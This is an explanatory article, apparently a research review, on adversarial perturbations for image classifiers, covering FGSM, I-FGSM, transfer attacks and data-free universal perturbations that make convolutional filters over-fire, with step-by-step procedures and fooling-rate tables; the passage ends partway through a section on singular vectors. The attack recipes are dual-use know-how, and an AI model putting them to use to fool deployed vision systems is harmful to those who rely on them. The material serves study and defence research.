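# Adversarial perturbations that make network filters fire on unseen images, and momentum-based attacks

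## Filters, activations and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an input that makes a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. In image recognition, the change is usually a pattern added to the pixel values, faint enough that a person overlooks it or takes it for noise. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave the altered pictures their usual name, "adversarial examples", in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs in ways that were hard to see, and a well-known image classifier then labelled every one an ostrich.

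A vision network computes an image's label from the responses of many small pattern detectors, called filters. Any perturbation that changes the label does so by changing those responses. Some attacks directly make filters respond strongly to images that lack the patterns they detect. Others target the label and refine the perturbation over several steps, and some of these use momentum, which carries information from earlier steps into each new one. Both kinds of perturbation can also work on images and networks that were not used to compute them.

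### From pixels to activations

A digital colour picture is a grid of numbers from 0 to 255 in three channels (red, green and blue). A convolutional layer slides a set of filters, also known as kernels, across this grid. Each filter is a small block of learned weights. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, since each colour needs its own. As Dumoulin and Visin (2016) describe in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, the layer multiplies every weight by the number it overlaps at each position and adds up the products. It usually also adds a constant called the bias. The total is the filter's response to that patch, and it is high when the bright and dark parts of the patch line up with the positive and negative weights. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so one that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to the same edge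 anywhere else.

The response next passes through a non-linearity. In many vision networks this is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the activation, and a filter "fires" where its activation is large. The activations of one filter at all positions make up its feature map. A 3 by 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time fits in 222 by 222 positions on a 224 by 224 pixel image, or 224 by 224 if the layer first adds a border of zeros.

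Each filter in a layer produces one feature map, and the next layer takes these maps as its input channels, much as the first layer takes the three colours. The first layer of AlexNet, a 2012 network that set off much of the later work on image recognition, has 96 filters, so each filter in its second layer spans 96 maps and has 96 × 5 × 5 = 2,400 weights. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The last layers combine what remains into one score per label. Szegedy and colleagues write the whole network as nested functions, φ(x) = φ_K(… φ₂(φ₁(x)) …), where a typical layer computes max(0, Wx + b) from its weights W and biases b.

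Because of this nesting, a later layer can amplify a change that an earlier one passes on. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which each layer of AlexNet could stretch a change in its input. The limit was 2.75 for the first layer, between 7 and 11 for the next four, and between 3 and 4 for the last three. The product of these limits, almost 800,000, is an upper bound for the whole network. Real perturbations may grow far less, because the change that one layer passes on is rarely the one that the next layer amplifies most. Finding large limits therefore does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small limits would have ruled them out.

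### The perturbation and its budget

If x is the original image and δ is the perturbation, the perturbed image is x + δ. It is an adversarial example if the network labels x correctly and x + δ wrongly, while a person would still give both the same label. To keep δ small, researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the most that any single pixel value may change. With a budget of 10, each colour value can rise or fall by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 4% of the range. Papers that rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 write the same budget as 10/255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept ε at 16 or below in most of their experiments, on the grounds that people see such changes as slight noise, if at all. Some papers instead limit the overall length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which allows a large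 change to a few pixels.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose in advance. The difference matters most when many labels are similar. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, includes many breeds of dog, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from one kind of sled dog to another.

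### One filter with 27 weights

A single filter shows why a computed perturbation has a much larger effect than noise of the same strength. Suppose that each of the filter's 27 weights is either +0.1 or −0.1 and that the budget allows each pixel value to change by at most 10. An attacker who knows the weights adds 10 to every pixel value under a positive weight and subtracts 10 from every pixel value under a negative one. Each of the 27 products of weight and pixel value then rises by 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the filter's response rises by 27.

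If a coin toss decides each sign, every product still changes by 1, but some go up and others down, so most of the changes cancel. The total shift has mean zero and standard deviation √27, about 5.2. Guessing all 27 signs correctly would take about 134 million attempts on average.

If the filter's response to a patch of bare wall is −15, ReLU turns it into an activation of zero. The matched perturbation raises the response to 12, so the filter fires even though its pattern is not on the wall. A perturbation with random signs raises the response above zero about once in 1,300 tries.

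*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that with n inputs and weights of typical size m, the matched perturbation shifts the response by εmn. Random signs shift it by about εm√n, which is smaller by a factor of √n because random contributions mostly cancel while aligned ones add up in full. This factor is 5.2 for 27 inputs. It would be 49 for the 2,400 inputs of a second-layer filter in AlexNet, and about 388 for all the colour values of a 224 by 224 picture.

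Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showed that the damage grows like √n, not in proportion to n as Goodfellow and colleagues had concluded. Designers normally start training with smaller weights for neurons with more inputs, to keep the scale of their responses steady, so typical weights shrink like 1/√n. If the example filter had four times as many inputs, 108, its weights would halve to 0.05. The matched shift would then double to 54, while the random one would stay at 5.2. The ratio of the computed perturbation's effect to the random one's grows like √n in both analyses.

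Whole networks show much the same gap. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that where the boundary between two labels is nearly flat, random noise must be about √n times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label, where n is the number of input dimensions. This factor is about 400 for the ImageNet networks they tested. They also predicted that an attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions would need a perturbation only ten times the minimum, and measurements on two ImageNet networks came within about 4% of that prediction. A perturbation can therefore change an image's label even when it is far from the best one for that image, so a pattern that wasn't fitted to the image could also work.

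In the most direct test of input size, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side, with each network trained at only one resolution. Adversarial examples became easier to build as resolution rose. One of the sturdier networks classified photographs of vegetable seeds and had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns to resist perturbed images by training on them. The mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell by a factor of 5.6 between the lowest resolution and the highest. For a single freshly initialised neuron, it would have fallen about 39-fold, in proportion to the number of pixels. Adversarial training may explain some of the difference, since Simon-Gabriel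 and colleagues found that strong regularisation of this kind dampens the effect of input size. It is still unclear whether the trend comes from the geometry of high-dimensional images or from the way people build networks.

### FGSM and I-FGSM

A deep network has no single list of weights whose signs an attacker could copy. The gradient of the loss takes their place. The loss J(x, y) is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label y, and its gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is the 27-weight trick with gradient signs in place of weight signs:

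x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient by backpropagation (the procedure also used to train networks), keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in that direction. For a linear classifier, no perturbation within the budget does more harm. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, with a budget of a quarter of the pixel range, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

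For a deep network FGSM is an approximation, because the gradient at x need not hold all the way to x′. Kurakin and colleagues replaced the one large step with several small ones. Their "basic iterative method" is now better known as I-FGSM:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) )

Each round computes a new gradient at the current image, moves every pixel value by a small step α, and clips any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the range 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1 and, for ε = 16, twenty rounds. Many later papers fix the number of rounds T and set α = ε/T, so that the total change cannot exceed ε. For a targeted attack, the formula uses the loss for the label the attacker wants, with a minus sign in place of the plus so that this loss falls.

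A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Its output is a linear function of the pixels as long as no response crosses zero, and each crossing leads into a new piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that an image and its FGSM version usually lie on different pieces, and that a path in the FGSM direction crosses more borders than a path in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation. The result does refute the literal claim that both images share one piece. It is weaker evidence against the arithmetic of the 27 weights, because a path can cross many borders at which the slope hardly changes, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that predictions from the gradient alone came close to the damage they measured.

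### Access to the network

Both formulas need the gradient, and computing it by backpropagation requires the network's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the network but may be able to submit images and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST lists the case of an attacker who has the weights but none of the training data. Anyone who downloads a published network and computes a perturbation from it without images is in this position.

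An attacker without the weights can still use FGSM or I-FGSM by way of a stand-in. The surrogate network is one whose weights the attacker does have. The attacker computes the perturbation on it and then shows the perturbed image to the target network, whose weights stay out of the calculation. If the target network also gives a wrong label, the perturbation has transferred. (The "target" in "target network" has nothing to do with targeted attacks. An untargeted attack has a target network too.)

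Success on the surrogate is a poor guide to transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed perturbations on a surrogate called ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with a budget of 16 and ten rounds for I-FGSM. They then counted the share of perturbed images that each network labelled wrongly, the attack success rate:

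| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |

VGG-16 is another convolutional network, while ViT, a vision transformer, has a quite different design. The iterative attack is almost perfect on the network whose gradients it uses, but it does worse than the simpler single-step attack on both VGG-16 and ViT. Adding momentum later partly fixed this weakness.

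### Three senses of "unseen"

Papers describe a perturbation as working on "unseen" data or models, and the word covers three separate tests.

In one test, the attacker computes δ from some photographs, or from none, and adds it to new photographs of the same general kind, keeping the network unchanged. This makes sense only for a perturbation meant for more than one image, such as a universal perturbation, which is a single fixed pattern for most images. FGSM and I-FGSM, as written above, compute a new δ for every image.

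A harder version uses images from another dataset, or from outside the range of the training data, such as satellite pictures for a network trained on everyday photographs. The correct label may then be missing from the network's list, which would make the attack success rate meaningless. Researchers can still measure the activations or the fooling rate, which is how often adding the perturbation changes the predicted label.

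A transfer test changes the network but can keep the same images, and the new network can differ from the original in design, training data or both. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits in half and trained three small networks. The first two learned from the same half but had layers of different sizes. The third had the same design as the first but learned from the other half. Perturbations computed on the first network made it misclassify every test digit. The same perturbed digits gave an error rate of 26.2% on the second network and 5.9% on the third, where random noise of similar strength gave 2.4%. When they made the perturbations about two-thirds stronger, the third network's error rate rose to 43%, so a transfer result means little without the size of the perturbation.

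Results for one sense of "unseen" do not carry over to the others. A pattern that changes one network's labels for thousands of new photographs may not affect a network with different filters. A perturbation fitted to a single photograph may fool several networks but have little effect on the next photograph, where the gradient has different signs. Some experiments change the images and the network at once, and if the perturbation fails, the result alone cannot show which change was responsible.

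## Making filters fire without using any images

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced the universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that causes a network to misclassify most images it is added to. An attacker who has such a pattern can apply it to new images without computing more gradients.

Their algorithm builds the pattern from training images. It adds the current pattern to each image in turn. If this changes the label, the algorithm moves on to the next image. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that brings the perturbed image to the boundary with another label, adds that change to the pattern and trims the result to the budget. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) gives these steps, along with a target fooling rate that the attacker sets, and uses them to attack software for mobile phone networks.

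The algorithm needs many images because every update depends on a boundary near some particular image. *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) reports that with 500 images, the algorithm fooled VGG-16 on 25% of test images and GoogLeNet, another convolutional network of the same period, on 17%. The full version, which usually uses 10,000 images, reached 78% and 80% respectively. When Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, ran the algorithm on random noise instead of photographs, the resulting pattern fooled GoogLeNet on 10.6% of images, about as many as a random perturbation (10.3%).

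An attacker who has downloaded a network without its training data has all of the network's filters but no images to push across a decision boundary.

### Fast Feature Fool

The first method to work from the filters alone came from Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*. They gave up the goal of changing a label and tried to make the filters in every convolutional layer fire as strongly as possible. False activations in one layer mislead the filters in the next, and the disturbance builds up until the last layers have little to go on from the real picture. The loss is

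L(δ) = −log( l̄₁(δ) · l̄₂(δ) · … · l̄_K(δ) )

where l̄ᵢ(δ) is the mean activation of layer i, after ReLU, when δ is the input, and K is the number of layers. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Fill δ with random values between −10 and 10.
2. Feed δ to the network by itself, as if it were a picture, and record the mean activation of each convolutional layer.
3. Compute the loss and backpropagate it to δ, leaving the network's weights alone.
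4. Update δ with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.1.
5. Clip every value of δ to the range from −10 to 10.
6. After every 300 updates, shrink δ to the range from −5 to 5.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop when the loss levels off or the fooling rate on 1,000 held-out images peaks.

Step 6 shrinks δ to counter a side effect of clipping. Once a value reaches 10, clipping cancels any further increase. Adam moves a value by roughly 0.1 per update if its gradient keeps the same sign, so a value can cross the whole range in about 200 updates, and soon most of δ is stuck at the limits. Shrinking δ keeps its pattern and makes room for more changes.

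The input in step 2 is far outside the training distribution. Photographs use most of the range from 0 to 255, while δ spans 20 units, less than 8% of it. δ is an almost flat picture with a faint texture, and a filter that fires on it may not misfire when δ is added to a photograph. For the filter with 27 weights from the previous section, the matched perturbation raises the response by 27. On a flat background where the response is 0, it rises to 27 and the filter fires. On a patch of a photograph where the response is −40, it rises only to −13, and ReLU still returns zero. Fast Feature Fool assumes that patterns which excite filters on their own will also excite enough of them when added to real images.

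### Why a product and not a sum

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the gradient that drives the optimisation is

∇ log(l̄₁ · … · l̄_K) = ∇l̄₁/l̄₁ + … + ∇l̄_K/l̄_K

Each layer's gradient gets a weight of one over that layer's mean activation. A layer with a mean activation of 1 therefore gets ten times the weight of a layer with a mean activation of 10. With a plain sum, both layers would get the same weight.

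Raising the weaker layer's activation increases the product more than raising the stronger layer's by the same amount. If two layers have activations of 10 and 1, raising the first to 11 increases the product from 10 to 11, while raising the second to 2 increases it to 20. Either change would increase the sum from 11 to 12, so an optimiser that maximised the sum could increase only the activation of whichever layer is easiest to excite.

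Mopuri and Garg found that using the product of the layers' activations gave stronger perturbations than using their sum. They attributed this to the product forcing activations in all layers to rise. This is slightly overstated, since the product also grows if only one layer's activation does, though each further unit gained in that layer then counts for less.

The product also removes differences of scale between layers. Doubling all the activations in one layer adds the constant log 2 to the logarithm of the product and doesn't change the gradient. Taking the logarithm also avoids numbers too small to optimise easily. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, so if each had a mean activation of 0.01, the raw product would be 10⁻²⁶.

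### Adam already contains momentum

Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, follows a running average of gradients, in which the old average normally has a weight of 0.9 and the new gradient 0.1. It divides this average by an estimate of the gradient's typical size, so its steps are roughly equal for all pixel values.

The running average is a form of momentum, so attacks that make filters over-fire have used momentum from the start. GD-UAP, the 2018 method of Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, also uses Adam. Neither team compared Adam with an optimiser that has no momentum, so momentum's contribution can't be determined from their fooling rates.

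### First results

Mopuri and Garg used a budget of 10 and tested each pattern on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In the white-box test, which used the same network that supplied the gradients, the pattern changed the label of 80.9% of images for CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and 81.6% for VGG-F, another small network. The rates were lower for deeper networks: 56.4% for GoogLeNet, 47.1% for VGG-16 and 43.6% for VGG-19.

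The lower rates may be partly due to the optimisation. When Mopuri and Garg started from the finished VGG-F pattern instead of random values, the rates for the three deeper networks rose by a little over two points, so the random start had not led to the best available pattern.

The patterns also transferred to the other networks, with fooling rates from 31% to 56% and an average of 41%. The GoogLeNet pattern fooled VGG-16 nearly as often (40.9%) as VGG-16's own pattern did, so much of the effect on VGG-16 must come from something the two networks share.

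Computing a pattern took one to two minutes on a single graphics card, compared with one to four hours for the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. That algorithm did better only when it had enough images, about 10,000 for networks such as GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

### GD-UAP and the range prior

GD-UAP keeps the product but replaces each layer's mean activation with its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared activations. Raising any activation in the layer by 1 increases the mean by the same amount, but it increases the norm more where filters already fire strongly. For two activations of 4 and 1, raising the larger by 1 increases the norm by 0.98, while raising the smaller by 1 increases it by only 0.35. When Mopuri and colleagues compared the two measures on three networks, with real images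 in the loss, the norm raised the fooling rate by 1.3 to 5.1 points.

GD-UAP also made the rescaling adaptive. After every update, it measures the share of values in δ that have reached the limit, and it halves δ once that share almost stops growing. A fixed schedule can do harm late in the process, when 300 updates may be too few for δ to fill the range again.

GD-UAP decides when to stop by measuring the fooling rate on 1,000 photographs from an unrelated collection, Pascal VOC. The method is "data-free" only in the sense that its loss uses no photographs. The attacker still needs some pictures, which can be of almost anything, to choose which version of δ to keep.

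The most important change is that GD-UAP can add δ to artificial noise instead of feeding the network δ alone, which is an unnatural input. The noise is Gaussian, with the same mean as the training images and 99.9% of its values between 0 and 255. If the mean is near the middle of that range, the standard deviation is about 39, roughly four times the budget. Random cropping, blurring and rotation add variety. Mopuri and colleagues call this a range prior because the noise matches the scale of real images but not their content. The noise alone produces sizeable filter responses, as a photograph would, and δ has to increase the activations further.

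A "data prior" replaces the noise with real training images. The loss still contains only activations, so it doesn't use the labels.

The white-box fooling rates, again with a budget of 10 and 50,000 validation images, were:

| Network | Random noise | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP, no prior | GD-UAP, range prior | GD-UAP, training images | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
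| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 80.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| VGG-F | 12.6% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 56.4% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 47.1% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 43.6% | 40.7% | 64.7% | 75.5% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | – | 29.8% | 37.3% | 66.7% | 84.0% |

Without a prior, GD-UAP did slightly worse than Fast Feature Fool on both VGG networks. Most of its advantage there came from the noise, which added 18 points on VGG-16 and 24 on VGG-19. On ResNet-152, by far the deepest of the six networks, noise added less than 8 points while real images added 37, so noise of the right scale is evidently a poor substitute for photographs in that network.

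With training images, the over-firing loss matched or came close to the label-based algorithm on most networks and beat it on GoogLeNet, but it trailed by 17 points on ResNet-152. On the other networks, an attacker can thus do nearly as much harm by making filters fire indiscriminately as by pushing images across label boundaries.

The random baseline is somewhat too easy to beat. Mopuri and colleagues drew its values uniformly between −10 and 10, which gives a root mean square size of 5.8. An optimised pattern has many values at the limits, so its root mean square size can be close to 10. Random noise of equal strength would probably change more labels than the baseline's 8 to 13%, but hardly enough to account for the optimised patterns' 60 to 90%.

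Simple image processing weakens these patterns considerably. A bilateral filter, which smooths fine texture but preserves edges, cut the fooling rate of the range-prior pattern on GoogLeNet from 71.4% to 21.5%. It also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 69.7% to 60.3%. JPEG compression at a quality of 75% lowered accuracy by only about 2 points but left the fooling rate at 51.2%.

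### Segmentation and depth

Since the over-firing loss contains no labels, it also applies to networks that don't classify whole images. Mopuri and colleagues used it unchanged on segmentation networks, which assign a category to every pixel. These networks are usually scored by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The pattern made with the range prior reduced this score from 46.2 to 10.4 on a network derived from AlexNet, and from 74.9 to 58.7 on one derived from ResNet-101. Random noise lowered the score by less than 2 points on each of the four networks tested.

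They also attacked two versions of Monodepth, a network that estimates distances from a single photograph. The share of pixels with an acceptably accurate depth fell from 83% to 46% in the version built on ResNet-50, and from 80% to 66% in the one built on VGG. Always returning the average depth from the training set would have scored 64%.

When Mopuri and colleagues included real street scenes in the loss, the ResNet-50 version was still accurate on 71% of pixels, but its errors were much larger, and it often missed nearby objects altogether. How harmful a pattern looks therefore depends on whether one counts the errors or measures their size.

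### Better stand-ins for photographs

Later methods mostly looked for artificial pictures that resemble photographs more closely than noise does. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes one that first synthesises pictures representing the network's different labels, then trains a generator to produce perturbations that fool the network on them. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-Box Attack*, used artificial jigsaw images as training samples. They also found repetitive patterns that fool networks without any optimisation. Some networks therefore fail on regular textures that nobody fitted to their filters, which makes the fooling rates in this field harder to interpret.

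*TRM-UAP* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) also changed the loss. For any negative response, ReLU's output and gradient are both zero. Fast Feature Fool and GD-UAP therefore get no gradient from a filter that isn't firing, even when a slight push would make it fire. TRM-UAP uses the responses before ReLU. It raises the norm of the positive ones and lowers the norm of the negative ones, which makes slightly negative responses positive. The rest of the loss then pushes them higher.

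In tests with patterns computed on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, the negative part of the loss added about 8 to 18 points to the fooling rate.

TRM-UAP also leaves out the later layers. On ResNet-152 it uses the first 30% of the layers for positive responses and the first 20% for negative ones. Early filters tend to detect generic features that many networks share, so Liu and colleagues expected patterns aimed at these filters to transfer better. For input they used noise and smoothed jigsaw pictures, which became more complex as the optimisation went on.

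Their paper also shows that fooling rates from different laboratories are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues reran GD-UAP in their own set-up and got 90.0% on VGG-16, where Mopuri and colleagues had reported 63.1%. On GoogLeNet they got 45.9% instead of the reported 71.4%. Set-up alone can evidently shift a result by more than 25 points in either direction.

Yan and Tian's 2025 attack targets the weights instead of the activations. A linear layer stretches changes in some directions more than in others. Szegedy and colleagues calculated limits on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a change. A change can grow by the product of these limits only if it reaches every layer in the direction that layer stretches most. Yan and Tian compute this direction for each layer as the leading right singular vector of its weight matrix, then optimise δ so that the change reaching each layer lines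 up with it.

They report a fooling rate of 93.4% on VGG-16, which is 30 points above the original figure for GD-UAP but only 3 points above the figure Liu and colleagues got when they reran it.

Yan and Tian also tested attackers who have only the first part of a network. According to their abstract, the success rate drops by only 4% when the attacker has access to half the linear layers. That is true of AlexNet, where the rate fell from 94.0% to 90.0%, and of GoogLeNet, but on VGG-16 it fell from 93.4% to 67.1%.

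### The perturbation as its own training image

*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) gets varied pictures from δ itself. A network that assigns one label to the whole of δ may assign other labels to parts of it. DenseNet-121, for example, classified one of the paper's patterns as a safe, but enlarged pieces of it as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine.

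PSP-UAP adds the current δ to random noise, cuts out random regions, enlarges them to full size and uses these crops as the images to attack. It also rotates, rescales or shuffles the crops, and gives more weight to those on which δ has had little effect so far. Apart from these weights, the loss is still the GD-UAP product of L2 norms. Rotating or shuffling the crops improved the attack, while doing the same to plain noise made it worse, which supports the idea that the crops contain useful structure.

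With a budget of 10, PSP-UAP reached 96.3% on VGG-16 and 85.7% on ResNet-152, where TRM-UAP had reached 67.5%. Earlier over-firing attacks therefore had low rates on ResNet-152 because the attacks were weak, not because the network's filters are hard to excite.

Lee and colleagues also compared PSP-UAP with SGA-UAP, a 2023 attack that learns from ImageNet photographs. For patterns computed on ResNet-152, SGA-UAP did better on ResNet-152 itself (94.0%), but PSP-UAP did better on all four other networks, including VGG-16 (88.6% against 81.8%). Photographs seem to help δ fit the network it was computed on more than they help it transfer to others, although SGA-UAP did better on average when both attacks used GoogLeNet.

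These rates depend heavily on the budget. For a pattern computed on ResNet-50 and tested on Inception-v3, the fooling rate rose from 29% with a budget of 8 to 42% with 10 and 74% with 16. The rates are also much lower on adversarially trained networks. The ResNet-152 pattern changed only 19.8% and 13.1% of labels on two Inception-type networks trained with a form of this defense.

The tuning weakens the claim that the method is data-free. Lee and colleagues chose several settings using 1,000 ImageNet training images, and they set the share of layers included in the loss separately for each network, from 20% on Inception-v3 to 100% on AlexNet and the VGG networks. An attacker without suitable images would have to guess these settings.

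### Modern networks

Nearly all of these results concern networks designed between 2012 and 2019. Lee and colleagues also tried PSP-UAP and TRM-UAP on two designs from 2022. ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network. DeiT3 is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and combines information from them through a mechanism called attention, so convolutional filters play only a small part in it. The fooling rates were:

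| Pattern computed on | Method | On ConvNeXt-B | On DeiT3 | Average on five older networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | TRM-UAP | 40.7% | 10.1% | 34.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | PSP-UAP | 86.6% | 13.9% | 59.5% |
| DeiT3 | TRM-UAP | 14.2% | 6.7% | 36.0% |
| DeiT3 | PSP-UAP | 20.0% | 9.5% | 43.1% |

Over-firing still works very well on the modern convolutional network if the attacker has its weights. It fails on the transformer even with the weights, reaching a rate of 9.5%, which is about what random noise achieved on the older networks.

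Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to both methods having been designed for convolutional networks. Their experiment can't show whether transformers resist universal patterns or the loss targets the wrong parts of the transformers. They note that universal attacks that use photographs also transfer poorly to transformers. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) likewise cites recent studies on the limits of universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks.

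The patterns computed on DeiT3 had almost no effect on DeiT3, yet they changed 36 to 43% of labels on the older networks. This is probably because the older networks are sensitive to many kinds of structured texture at this strength, not because the patterns over-excited DeiT3. The results for patterns found without optimisation also suggest this. A moderate fooling rate on AlexNet or VGG-16 is therefore weak evidence that an attack has found something specific about filters, while a rate of 87% on ConvNeXt-B is much stronger evidence.

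Two papers use these techniques to protect images and models. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses TRM-UAP's jigsaw pictures, in the same order from simple to complex, to compute a pattern that owners can add to their pictures to disrupt AI editing. *LymphNode* (2026) uses the GD-UAP loss for access control, saturating a model's features to make the model useless to people without permission. Whoever sets up the access control has the model's weights, so the pattern doesn't need to transfer to other networks.

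## Why one perturbation works on images and datasets it never saw

A pattern that makes filters fire on noise could still do nothing to a photograph, because the photograph's own content might outweigh it. Mopuri and colleagues looked inside VGG-16 to see what happens when the two meet. They added their GD-UAP patterns to photographs and measured how far each layer's activations moved:

shift = ‖lᵢ(x + δ) − lᵢ(x)‖ / ‖lᵢ(x)‖

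Here lᵢ(x) is the list of all activations in layer i for the image x, and the bars stand for the L2 norm. A shift of 0.5 means the change has half the norm of the original activations, and a shift of 2 means it has twice their norm.

The shift grew steadily with depth, as it should if each layer adds to the disturbance it receives. Patterns computed with the help of real images caused larger shifts than patterns computed without them. At the input of the last layer, which turns features into label scores, the results were:

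| Perturbation | Relative shift | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0006 | 8.6% |
| GD-UAP, no prior | 0.867 | 45.5% |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 1.142 | 63.1% |
| GD-UAP, training images | 3.169 | 77.8% |

The strongest pattern changes the activations by about three times the size of those the photograph produces by itself, so the last layer's input comes mostly from the perturbation. The 0.06% shift reported for random noise looks too low, because a shift that small could change a label only where two labels had almost equal scores, yet the noise changed 8.6% of labels.

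Mopuri and colleagues take the match between the two columns as an explanation of why over-firing fools networks. Four perturbations can show only an association, and two unrelated measures would rank them in the same order by chance once in 24 times. The perturbations also differ in more than the shift they cause, and better information about real images could raise both the shift and the fooling rate without one causing the other. Testing for a cause would require cancelling the shift in a layer and checking whether the correct label came back.

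### Image and perturbation do not simply add up

In its basic form, GD-UAP maximizes the network's response to the perturbation δ alone. The simplest explanation for why this works on photographs would be that responses add, so that f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ), where x is the photograph and f is the output of the last convolutional layer. Adding δ to a photograph would then change its features by exactly f(δ).

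Mopuri and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by comparing ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ with ‖f(δ)‖ at several points during the optimisation. The two values would be equal if the network's responses were additive. They were far from equal but strongly correlated.

The filter with 27 weights shows how both can be true. Where a photograph already gives a response of 20, the matched perturbation raises the activation by the full 27, so the effects add exactly. Where the photograph pushes the response below zero, as on the bare wall, ReLU removes some or all of the perturbation's effect. A pattern that produces a stronger response on its own raises the total above zero in more places, which explains the correlation.

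Mopuri and colleagues' test cannot support their conclusion that the network is not locally linear. Local linearity means that small changes to a given photograph have proportional effects. The test uses f(δ), the network's response to an almost empty picture, which activates a different set of filters, so a network could be linear around every photograph and still fail.

### Swapping the images

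The label-flipping algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs photographs, so one can ask what happens when it gets the wrong ones. Mopuri and colleagues ran it with 10,000 images from Places-205, a collection of scene photographs, against networks trained on ImageNet. They also did the reverse. The fooling rates were:

| Network | Training data | Label-flipping, images from the other collection | GD-UAP, no photographs |
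|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 28.2% | 71.4% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 73.1% | 87.0% |
| GoogLeNet | Places-205 | 52.5% | 83.4% |
| CaffeNet | Places-205 | 77.2% | 88.6% |

For the ImageNet version of GoogLeNet, the label-flipping algorithm's rate of 28.2% is about 50 points below its rate with ImageNet's own photographs, but above the 10.6% it reached with Gaussian noise. GD-UAP's figures don't show this dependence on the choice of photographs, though swapping them is a weak test of a method whose loss uses no photographs.

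Mopuri and Garg computed Fast Feature Fool patterns on networks trained on ImageNet, then tested them on networks of the same design trained on Places-205, whose filters had learned from different data. The fooling rate changed by 4.0 points for VGG-16 and 6.1 for GoogLeNet, compared with 18.9 and 24.5 points for label-flipping patterns.

Mopuri and Garg see this as evidence that patterns made without data are more general. The fooling rates of these patterns change less after the swap, but they also started lower. If every change was a drop, the label-flipping pattern would still fool the Places-205 version of VGG-16 on about 59% of images, compared with 43% for Fast Feature Fool. Both kinds of pattern evidently exploit something networks learn from objects and scenes alike.

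### Directions that layers amplify

One possible explanation is that a network's early layers amplify changes in certain directions for almost any image. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, searched for such directions using a layer's Jacobian, J(x), the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each pixel value. A small perturbation δ changes the layer's output by about J(x)δ, so the most disruptive δ is the one that makes J(x)δ largest within the size limit. Its direction is a generalised singular vector of J(x).

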